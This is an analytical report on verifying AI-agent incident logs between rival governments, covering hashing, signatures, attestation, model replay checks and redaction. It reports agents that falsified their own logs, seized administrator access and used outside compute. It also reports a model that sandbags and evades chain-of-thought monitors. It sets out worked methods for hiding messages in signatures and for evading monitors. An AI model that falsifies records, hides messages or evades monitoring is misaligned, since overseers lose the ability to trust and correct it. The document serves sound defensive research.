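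These checks don't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two trees and showing each to a different audience. Each tree would grow properly, so the audiences would notice the problem only by comparing roots. If two roots have the operator's signature and the same number of entries but different hashes, they are proof of cheating that the operator cannot deny.

In practice, hardly anyone makes this comparison. Laurie and colleagues call it "gossip" and leave the method undefined. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardised or deployed a gossip method, and that the current system has no mechanism for checking that an operator shows everyone the same log. Browsers typically require timestamps from two logs, but the certification authority chooses which approved logs to use. Chrome also checks a small share of timestamps to see whether operators have added the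 entries they promised, which catches missing entries rather than double trees.

Kong and colleagues propose that monitors exchange the roots they have seen and jointly sign the version they agree on. Their prototype ran with 32 monitors and could withstand eight dishonest ones. The design needs at least 2f + 1 monitors to withstand f dishonest ones, so three depositories would be enough if only one might cheat. If Washington and Beijing each controlled one and both might cheat, the design would need five depositories.

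Comparing roots should be easier for governments than for browsers. There are billions of browsers, and asking about a certificate can reveal which websites a person visits. Five depositories could send one another their latest roots once an hour in a text message. A year of roots at ten-minute intervals would take up only about 10 megabytes. By contrast, the monitoring company SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every certificate log, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

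However, an outsider who holds only the roots of an AI company's logs cannot tell what the logs contain, whereas certificate monitors can read every entry and spot a suspicious one. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* also describes certificate log failures so severe that operators had to retire a log and certificate authorities had to switch to others. Developers should therefore deposit every root in at least two places, even if they trust both.

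### Simmons and the hidden message

Two rival governments faced a similar problem long before the web. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on monitoring equipment that one country would place on another's territory to detect secret nuclear tests. The monitoring country wanted proof that the host had not forged the data. The host wanted to read everything the equipment sent, in case it was also being used for spying. Encrypting the data in the usual way would have satisfied the monitoring country, but the host would not have been able to read it.

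The solution was to let the host read the data without being able to forge it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit reading. The equipment adds 16 zeros to the reading and encrypts the result with a secret key. The host holds a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them, so it can inspect each reading before passing it on. If the host makes up a message, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. Modern signatures work on a similar principle, but a forgery is far less likely to succeed.

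Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) extended the idea by combining two or more such systems, each supplied by a different party. Each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all of them conspire. Outsiders can also check the result. For AI logs, the company, the two governments and a neutral depository could each sign every root. This would prevent B from inventing a log to incriminate A, and would prevent A from discrediting a genuine log by publishing its own secret key and claiming that anyone could have forged it.

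Simmons also found that the monitor could hide messages in data the host had inspected. In the simplest version, the equipment has two secret keys, and messages made with either one decrypt to the same correct reading. The equipment uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host sees nothing wrong, because the reading is what it expected.

Digital signatures can carry much more. In a method published by Taher Elgamal, the signer picks a random number for each signature, and Simmons showed that the signer can use a secret message instead. Here is his procedure with toy numbers, where "mod" means the remainder after division:

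```
public key       5^3 mod 23 = 10
secret key       3
open message     10
hidden message   7, used in place of the random number
signature        x = 5^7 mod 23 = 17
                 y = 13, since 3 × 17 + 7 × 13 = 142,
                 and 142 mod 22 = 10, the open message
```

Anyone with the public key can confirm that 17 and 13 form a valid signature for the message 10. An accomplice who also knows the secret key can put that key into the last equation and solve for the hidden 7. Everyone else sees what looks like an ordinary signature with a random number in it.

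This matters if B supplies any of the equipment or software that signs A's logs. If each signature hid 32 bytes, 144 signatures a day would leak less than 5 kilobytes. Stealing a terabyte of model weights at that rate would take hundreds of thousands of years, but a secret access key would fit into one signature. A's engineers should therefore write their own signing software, or use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The operator of a certificate log could similarly track people by giving each a slightly different signature. To prevent this, Laurie and colleagues recommend using signature methods that need no random number, or giving everyone the same stored signature.

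Simmons later traced his discovery to American plans in the 1970s for sensors that would count Soviet missiles without revealing their locations. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018) gives reasons to treat the story with caution. Simmons wrote it down two decades later, and a reader of the blog doubted his account of the SALT II arms treaty, though the mathematics does not depend on the story. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that hidden messages were possible but thought them easy to prevent in practice.

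### Signed data from test-ban stations

A worldwide network now signs its monitoring data in much the way Simmons had in mind. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, collects readings from stations that detect explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air. The treaty has not entered into force, but about 90% of the 337 stations and laboratories planned in 89 countries already operate, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* reported in 2025 that the network sends 36 gigabytes of data a day.

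*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Sandia, 1996) recommended public-key signatures for the treaty's monitoring network. Many countries would be checking the data, and a shared secret key would have let any of them forge it as well.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the signing works. A security token at each station generates the secret key, and the equipment attaches a signature to each block of data. Computers in Vienna and in national data centres check the signatures, and if a signature fails, Vienna does not use the data to detect explosions. Switches report when somebody opens the equipment's locked enclosure. Commands to the station are also signed, so an impostor can't order a recalibration. A valid signature doesn't rule out a faulty or manipulated sensor,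 so analysts also compare each station's readings with those of the rest of the network.

The secret keys and certificates need regular maintenance. The CTBTO announced a three-day course for April 2026, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, to teach station staff to generate keys and install certificates on particular makes of recorder. If two governments want companies to sign their AI logs, the companies will need staff with the same training.

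Local institutions run the stations under contract, so the country being monitored looks after the equipment, as a developer would look after its own logging system. The best protection against tampering is to sign the data as close as possible to the sensor. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is probably the gateway through which it reaches the internet. Equipment there could sign each tool call before the agent or the company's staff could edit the record. Unlike an earthquake, an agent may be able to alter the record of its own activity, and some of OpenAI's agents did falsify their logs.

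### A black box for AI agents

Brömme, an independent researcher, published his draft on 3 September 2026, a week after OpenAI and the outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack. In his design, which he compares to an aircraft's black box, software captures an event, converts it to a fixed format, hashes it, and "anchors" the hash by depositing it outside the system the agents can reach. The software then issues a certificate recording the kind of event, the time and the method of checking. The logs stay with the company.

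The design covers messages between agents, requests to humans for approval, and actions on other systems, such as tool calls. In Brömme's example, a company whose team of agents repairs a cloud service would anchor six records: the first agent's finding, the handover to a second agent, that agent's recommendation, the human's approval, the exact commands a third agent ran, and the result. To investigate later whether the human had approved the commands before the agent ran them, an auditor could check the approval and the commands against their anchored hashes.

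Brömme prefers to anchor the hashes in a blockchain but accepts other depositories if users state whom they have to trust. A log that the company runs itself may reveal tampering, but users still have to trust the company. Fees and delays affect the order in which hashes reach a blockchain, so that order can be misleading. Brömme therefore wants a controller to number the events and link each one to the hash of the one before. In the hospital case, that would help B establish whether the first agent handed over the copying before or after it shut down the records system.

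The paper contains no measurements of speed, cost or security. Brömme acknowledges this and lists delays, cost, key handling and legal duties to delete data among the open questions. Deletion could be a problem for evidence exchange, because a root is of little use once its log has been deleted. A developer that deletes its transcripts after 30 days, for example, could prove only that they had existed.

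The most important limits of Brömme's system concern what happens before hashing. The system cannot recover an event it never captured, and an intruder who controls the capture software can suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme suggests signed records, keys held in hardware and independent monitoring of the recorder, but has not tested whether these would be enough.

Brömme argues that outside anchoring would have made it harder, in the Hugging Face case, to rewrite records captured before the agents tampered with them. That is true of entries the agents edited or deleted afterwards. But if an agent invented a tool call and the software recorded it as genuine, the hash would still have matched, even though the entry was false.

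Hash chains, Merkle trees, signatures and timestamps cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. Suppose the government of A had ordered the attack on the hospital and planned its excuse in advance. An official could have entered a harmless task at 21:05, let the company deposit the root at 21:10, and given the agent its real orders through a system that kept no log. B would still find every hash, signature and timestamp valid.

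## How can the receiver tell that a log is true and complete?

No single check detects all the ways a sealed log can mislead B. A planned cover-up is the hardest case, but a log can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. The agent may have invented a tool call, the company may have overlooked a second agent, or somebody may have run a modified model under the old name. Even a complete and accurate log may contain reasoning that has little to do with why the agent acted.

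| Failure | In the hospital case | Most useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries false when written | The harmless task set at 21:05 is a decoy | Compare the log with the hospital's records | Orders given where the hospital could not see them |
| Entries left out | A sends run 58213 but not run 58219 | Start from records that A does not control | Activity that nobody else recorded |
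| A different model | The company used a version trained to attack | Run the logged text through the named model again | Slight changes to the weights |
| Misleading reasoning | The agent writes that it saw a test server, but "knew" better | Repeat the task under changed conditions | A model that behaves differently when tested |

### Starting from the victim's records

The hospital's records are the best place to start because A did not write them. B can find invented entries by looking for A's log entries in the hospital's records, and missing entries by looking for the hospital's recorded events in A's log.

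Software can match times and addresses for every event, but a person may have to judge whether a match is real, since two entries can share a time and an address and still describe different commands. If there are too many to review, staff can draw a random sample. Let p be the share of the hospital's events that have no true counterpart in A's log, and k the number of events that staff check:

```
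chance of finding at least one = 1 - (1 - p)^k

p = 0.01, k = 300:   1 - 0.99^300 = 0.95
```

If 1% of the events lack a true counterpart, checking 300 events at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of events hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. Rarer gaps need more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for data-centre traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

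A sample can show no discrepancies even when the log omits an important event. If the hospital recorded 10,000 events and only one is missing from A's log, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. That event might be the second login, so staff should sample the routine events but check every login, large transfer and shutdown.

The sample also has to come from the hospital's records, because 300 entries drawn from A's log cannot include any that are missing from it. B could check every line that A sent, find them all true, and never learn about run 58219. The outside investigators at OpenAI avoided this problem by drawing their sample from the agents' message board.

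To check completeness, B needs a count that A does not control. Run numbers help a little, because a gap between 58213 and 58219 lets B ask about the five runs in between. A signed root that includes the number of entries stops the company from dropping entries later without being noticed. But a system that keeps no log leaves no gap in the numbering, so a cloud provider's bill, an internet company's traffic records or another victim's logs would be better evidence that something else was running.

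The hospital's records cover only its own network and may show several agents under one address. An intruder with administrator access may also have deleted entries.

B should be careful about what it reveals to A before it receives A's log. In the invented case, B told A about the login at 03:02, and A later produced a log that explained it. That log would have been more convincing if B had withheld a detail, such as how many files the second agent copied, and then found the right number in the log. B should still share the time and address, because A needs them to find the agent and stop it. B should also deposit a hash of its own records before the exchange. Otherwise, A may suspect that B changed them to create a mismatch.

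### What a chip can attest

Attestation is a chip's signed report of the software it is running. When a protected server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an outsider checks two signed reports, one covering the software on the main processor and one from the Nvidia AI chip. The system also encrypts the links between AI chips. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed the lack of support for several linked chips as the technology's central limitation, but it relied on older sources.

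For an incident log, the attested software would have to include the program that records the agent's activity and hashes the weights. B would then have a signed statement that a particular model had run with an unmodified recorder. The statement covers only what the machine loaded at startup, so it would not reveal an intruder who later exploited a bug in that software. It also does not cover any machine that never produced an attestation.

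The bigger difficulty is that A owns the machine and so has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat the main commercial protections by attaching inexpensive hardware to its memory. Intel's notice about the latest of these attacks, *TEE.fail* (2025), credits researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the protected environment on the main processor. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that such products are supposed to guard against exactly that.

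A company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider may accept this weakness, but B can't, because the party it wants to check has the machine, plenty of time and perhaps a government laboratory. A valid attestation from A's own data centre is therefore weak evidence that A's government didn't stage the incident.

Attestation gives B more evidence about the agent. An agent that gains administrator control of a network, as some of OpenAI's did, still can't attach a device to a memory chip without a person's help. So if B already accepts that the company is honest, attestation makes it less likely that the agent altered the recorder. It would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where the developer was cooperating but some agents had falsified entries.

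*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes newer work that ties an attestation to evidence that the server is a specific registered machine in a secured data centre. Rival governments would still have to trust whoever secures the building. Choosing a chip manufacturer is also difficult, because Beijing has reason to wonder whether Washington could make an American company sign a false statement, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese one.

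### Running the model again

B may also want to know whether the named model could have produced the text in the log. Someone with access to the model's weights can check them against a published hash, run the recorded prompts again, and compare the outputs with the log. The company should publish the hash before any incident, because otherwise it could train a model afterwards to match the log.

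Rerunning the model will often give different results even if everybody is honest. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the log can include the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Rounding is harder to control. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling.

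Such a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts may differ from that point on. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, even with random token selection switched off. Special software can remove the variation on fixed hardware, but few production systems work that way.

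Checkers can stop the differences from accumulating by feeding the model the recorded text instead of having it generate the text again. They then compare the model's calculations at each point with the record. This is also several times faster, because the model can process many tokens in parallel.

*TOPLOC* uses this approach. While the model generates text, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens. The fingerprint covers the 128 largest numbers in the last layer, because rounding affects large numbers least, and the provider compresses it to 258 bytes. The fingerprints for an agent's log of 5 million tokens would take up at most about 40 megabytes. The checker computes the same 128 numbers from the recorded text and counts how many differ substantially.

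*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 38 differences. Honest runs on different chips and software never had more than 28. Runs with a secretly changed prompt had at least 67, even when the change was only a short instruction to praise tacos. The method had no false positives or false negatives in these tests, which used four open models.

This would make it harder to swap the instructions in a log later. If the company replaced an order to attack the hospital with an order to test a server, the old fingerprints would no longer match the new text. But Ong and colleagues warn that very small changes to a prompt, or slight further training of the model, are much harder to detect. The gap for further training is worrying because even a little might make an ordinary model more willing to attack.

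Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic problem. A fingerprint of this kind shows that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. An official could write an innocent-looking log by hand, run it through the real model and save valid fingerprints for it.

Their own method checks the choice of each token. The software gives each candidate a score, adds a random number determined by the seed, and picks the candidate with the highest total. With invented numbers, the choice after "this server belongs to a" might look like this:

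```
candidate    model's score   random number   total
hospital     2.60            0.90            3.50
clinic       2.30            1.18            3.48
developer    0.70            0.40            1.10
```

The model should choose "hospital". If the log has "clinic" instead, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the log has "developer", the gap is 2.40, which suggests a different model, a different seed or a forged word.

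In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. The team also tried to detect several kinds of tampering, allowing 1% false alarms. Within 300 tokens, they could reliably detect a copy of the model with its weights rounded to four bits. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens on two of their three models, and subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000. On the third model, with a mixture of chips, the basic method could not reliably detect the smallest changes.

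These tests average the gaps over many tokens, so one rewritten sentence could go undetected in a long log. B should look at the individual gaps in any sentence its decision depends on. The method also requires the weights, so the two governments would have to agree on who runs the check and where. For an open-weight model, B could run the check alone if it had the log and the seed.

Two 2026 papers extend this idea. In *IMMACULATE*, an auditor sends random requests to a closed model as an ordinary user would, and only after receiving the answers asks the company to prove that they came from the model it names. This could show that the company usually runs that model, but not what it ran on the night of the attack. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes re-running recorded blocks of a closed model inside a protected server, allowing for small rounding differences. But the provider itself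 computes the original hashes, and the protected server has the weaknesses already described.

Other systems produce mathematical proofs that a calculation was correct. An early one needed 986 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving a log of 5 million tokens would have taken more than 150 years. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the steps, but its proof covers a simplified version of the model. The paper also states that proving a replay is not evidence that the original run took place.

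*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) aims to prove that a response came from the committed weights. The proof is meant to cover hidden prompts and reasoning, and it allows a small share of errors. Recreating a valid record afterwards would take at least as much computing as an honest run. That should deter a company that wants to save money on computing, but not a government covering up an attack.

Such a government could give the real model a harmless task and repeat it until the agent broke out of its test. In the hospital case, nine of the company's 50 repeat runs did so, so a forger might need only a few tries to get a promising start. The resulting log would pass every re-run test because the real model did generate it. The forger would still have to make each of the agent's actions match the hospital's records. A log deposited before the attack would be even harder to replace.

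### Watching the traffic

Taps on the cables of A's data centre would give B a record that the company did not choose. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that sits where traffic enters and leaves, computes a hash of it, and sends the hashes to the other side, while the company keeps the traffic. An inspector can later pick a hash and demand the matching data. That data would be checked at a separate facility so that the inspector need not read it.

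Both sides have to trust this arrangement. A passive splitter in the optical fibre sends the company a copy of the hashes, so the company can confirm that the device sends the inspector nothing else. The device removes places where the company could hide messages, such as the timing of packets and unused choices in their headers. Where security requires those choices to be random, the two sides generate the random numbers together.

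If such a tap had been running in the hospital case, the second agent's traffic would have left hashes that did not belong to run 58213. If B had known which hashes to ask about, it could have requested the matching data and discovered run 58219 much sooner. The tap could also help prevent false entries, since the company could not log a connection that had never crossed the wire.

The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would depend on physical monitoring of the whole facility to rule out hidden connections. It would also miss any computer outside that facility, and a government planning an attack would use a data centre with no tap. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used an outside computing environment, and a tap at OpenAI might have recorded their commands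 to it but not what happened there afterwards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, proposes six largely independent layers of evidence for checking whether countries follow rules on AI. Taps are one of the six. Each layer should provide meaningful evidence on its own, so that a country that cheats has to defeat several. Baker and colleagues did not design the scheme for incident logs, and the middle column here applies it to them.

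| Layer | What it could add to an incident log | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which software and model were running | Some already common, but open to circumvention |
| Network taps | Traffic missing from the log | Need research and vetted equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of large undeclared computation | Need research and trusted computers for analysis |
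| Whistleblower programmes | Orders that never reached the log | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Who set the task, and what they knew | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Independent evidence of planning | Already exists, but hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but they warn that people will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The three layers that rely on people are more readily available, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

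The scheme also addresses much larger activity, such as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A break-in may involve one or two agents for a few hours. Baker and colleagues think only two of the six layers, chip features and network taps, might cover small-scale use of a frontier model. Few people need to know about an operation that small, and its power use would fall within a power meter's margin of error.

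Later measurements support their doubts about meters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how much hidden computation could escape notice on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, far more than the hospital attack would need.

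For an incident, interviews may therefore be the most useful addition governments could arrange soon. B's investigators could ask to question the engineer who set the task at 21:05, by video and without sharing the exact questions in advance. An honest engineer may remember details that investigators can check, such as a message to a colleague about the test server. A trained officer could also prepare for such an interview, so it should count for less than a match with the hospital's records.

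### Can anyone rely on the agent's reasoning?

The model's reasoning in run 58213 is A's best evidence of an accident, but it is also the easiest part of the log to doubt. Even if the company proves that the model wrote this reasoning at that moment, it may not be why the model did what it did next.

OpenAI's own tests have made this doubt more serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast reported that a score for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

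OpenAI cautions that the evidence for Astra's ability to evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so, and that other tests suggest Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, but it still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's finding that the decline also appears in the company's standard evaluations, not only in tests that encouraged evasion.

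A clean record is also weak evidence. OpenAI cautions in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The card also describes models that reason about how they will be graded or monitored, so a model that expects investigators to read its reasoning might write it differently.

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so if Astra carried out a similar attack, investigators might learn less about why the agents acted as they did. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which the model repeats part of its internal calculation before producing text. Future models could be even harder to investigate. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until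 nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

Reasoning text is still worth requesting, but B should give more weight to sentences that incriminate the sender than to those that excuse it, because a guilty sender would have removed incriminating sentences and might have added excuses. An operator could also have told the model to write innocent reasoning, and the better control that OpenAI measured would make this easier. B would therefore also need the full instructions and a re-run to test whether the recorded text fits them.

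Experiments can test the agent's explanation without relying on its words. The agent claimed that it looked for another machine because the test server was not responding. In the company's repeat runs, it left its target in nine of 50 attempts with the server off and in none of 50 with the server on. If the server made no difference, the chance of all nine falling in the server-off group would be about 1 in 760. This supports the agent's explanation, unless the model recognised the runs with the server on as a test and behaved better because of it.

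### Is a rival's log worth anything?

Officials who distrust A may call its logs worthless, because a government that ordered an attack would also forge the evidence. Whether they are right depends on how often such a forgery would succeed.

Suppose B's officials think there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. After an accident, A could produce a package that passes B's checks 90% of the time. The other 10% allows for lost logs, wrong clocks and honest mistakes. If an attacker could fake such a package 60% of the time, the calculation is:

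```
attack, and the package passes:     0.20 x 0.60 = 0.12
accident, and the package passes:   0.80 x 0.90 = 0.72

chance of an attack = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72) = 14%
```

The evidence lowers the estimate from 20% to about 14%, which would change few decisions. If faking succeeds only 5% of the time, the 0.12 becomes 0.01 and the estimate falls to about 1.4%.

| Attacker's chance of faking a package | Estimate if the package passes | Estimate if it fails |
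|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 14% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 67% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 70% |

The objection is therefore correct only if an attacker can produce a convincing package as often as an innocent government can. That is nearly true for a log with no supporting evidence, which a competent agency could write in an afternoon. The objection is much weaker when the log matches hospital records the sender has never seen and comes with instructions deposited abroad before the break-in.

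A convincing package could even raise suspicion. If innocent companies were so disorganised that they produced one only 50% of the time, while attackers prepared theirs in advance and succeeded 60% of the time, a convincing package would raise the estimated probability of guilt from 20% to 23%. So B should perhaps be more suspicious of a perfect log that arrives an hour after the first telephone call than of an untidy one that arrives on the third day.

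Nobody has measured how often a government could fake such evidence, so these percentages can't settle a real case, but they are more useful for deciding which checks to add. A new check helps if it would catch forgeries that the existing ones miss. Suppose a second, independent check were like the first, in that 60% of forgeries and 90% of genuine evidence would pass it. Evidence that passed this check too would lower the estimate from 14% to 10%. But if the same forgeries pass both checks, the second adds nothing. A signature, an attestation and a chain of thought that all come from one company may therefore be worth little more than a single piece of evidence.

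The starting estimate also matters. Officials who start at 80% would still be at 18% after the stronger package, and might want more evidence before they stood down. They would also have to consider explanations other than an accident or an order from A's government. A log could clear the government and still record an attack by a dishonest employee, or by someone in a third country who hijacked the agent.

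### When the sender chooses what to send

These calculations assume that the sender has one package and B checks it. A sender with many logs can choose the one that looks best. Suppose A holds ten, and each would pass with the probabilities in the stronger example, independently of the others. An innocent government would almost certainly have at least one that passes, while an attacker would have a 40% chance of having one, up from 5% with a single log. A passing log would then lower B's estimate from 20% to about 9%, instead of 1.4%.

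B can reduce this advantage by choosing the logs itself from A's index of runs. If B picks three at random, an attacker would rarely have prepared all of them. But an innocent government would fail at least one of the three checks about 27% of the time, so B should treat a failure as a reason to ask questions. In the hospital case, a clock that was four minutes slow caused one apparent mismatch.

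Like the log, the index can be incomplete, because A can leave a run out of it. B should compare the index with the hospital's records and any deposited roots before choosing runs from it. An omission may be innocent, as with OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, but it would mislead B as much as a deliberate one.

A may also have good reason to withhold some items, such as another country's patient records. B can ask A to list each withheld item with its size, time, hash and the reason for withholding it. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A voluntary channel has no such rule, and would probably lose its members if it tried to adopt one. B can still give a package less weight if it omits the operator's instructions than if it omits only patients' names.

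## How can evidence be shown without giving away secrets?

A government may leave the operator's instructions out of an evidence package to hide an order to attack, or to protect a customer or a company's business secrets. Several techniques let the receiver check one fact in a log while the rest stays hidden. Redaction that the receiver can verify takes the fewest resources, and a machine that checks the log and outputs only yes or no takes the most. The right choice depends on the kind of secret, and one log can contain several.

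### What a raw log can reveal

A rival developer would probably want the reasoning text most, because it is useful for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on reasoning text can learn from the intermediate steps as well as the answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people who copy models this way may collect prompts, answers and reasoning together, which is how an activity log already stores them.

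How much this matters depends on how much text is shared. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) used training sets of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples, so the few hundred steps of run 58213 would add very little. But the 6 billion tokens assumed earlier for the Hugging Face logs would be on the scale of the copying that the US government accuses Chinese companies of. Much of the text would be repetitive, since the agents were all taking the same test, but a developer would still have good reason not to send it all.

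A single line can contain other secrets, such as a password, a command that exploits an unfixed flaw, or the rule that sets off a developer's monitoring tool. Account details can identify people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used request metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. A government can also expose its own methods. If A adds traffic records that the company could not have collected, B may work out that A's intelligence agencies were watching that network.

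### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before Bessent proposed the notification mechanism, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the copying was industrial in scale and went back to at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the companies sent their requests through cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection.

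The agencies also said that DeepSeek had prompted models to write out their step-by-step reasoning, which the developers restrict access to. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the Chinese state was directing the companies. They wrote only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

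China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and said Washington was using distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

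After this exchange, American officials would find it hard to justify sending reasoning text to Beijing. They might also worry that logs would reveal a defence against copying. The agencies advised developers to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, and a log from such an account would show that the developer suspected copying.

Chinese companies worry instead that sharing a log of requests to Claude or GPT through a reseller would give Washington evidence for its accusation. Kyle Chan also told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

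### How much does the receiver need to see?

The most restrictive position is to keep the two governments' discussions well away from companies' secrets. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the AI dialogue to be a modest exchange of testing methods and safety practices. They would keep Chinese access to American models, even for defensive purposes, off the agenda because they agree with Paul Triolo that such access is "politically radioactive". On this view, B's experts would never rerun the model themselves.

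But reading a log does not require access to the model. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), published two months earlier by the same two writers, called Cold War inspections and data exchanges instructive. It also endorsed Chan's suggestion that the two countries share limited information about AI incidents.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an incident mechanism would not require the two sides to trust each other first, and that it could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. For the mechanism to work without trust, the receiver needs enough detail to check the sender's claims. In October 2026, a group of investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times, Tencent replied that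 the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. Outsiders have little way to check that reply. If Tencent could prove which model each agent ran on and what task it had, the company could support its explanation without showing the rest of its logs.

### Redaction that the receiver can check

If a company deletes a field and writes "removed", it can later claim that the field contained something else. To prevent this, logging software can hash each field and include those hashes in the Merkle tree whose root the company deposits. The company hides a field by sending its hash in place of its contents. The receiver can still compute the root, so the company cannot change the hidden field without being caught.

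A plain hash is not enough to hide something that the receiver can guess. Suppose the company wants to conceal who set the agent's task, and B has a list of its 2,000 employees. B can hash each name and look for a match. The names and shortened hashes here are invented:

```
in the redacted log    operator: 7c1e...

B tries                j.marin     ->  04d9...
                       s.okafor    ->  7c1e...   match
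```

Hashing a network address does little to hide it, because the older and still common kind, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the software adds to the field before hashing it. A 128-bit salt gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each name, far too many to try. Every field needs its own salt, so that revealing one does not help anyone guess the others. To open a field later, A sends the contents and the salt, and B checks that together they produce the hash it already has. Mobile driving licences use this method to let people prove their age without showing their address.

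The software has to add the salts when it writes the log. If the company adds them after the incident, it gets a new root and loses the benefit of the early deposit. Salts also ease the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. If the company destroys a patient's name along with its salt, nobody can guess the name from the remaining hash, and the rest of the log can still be checked against the root.

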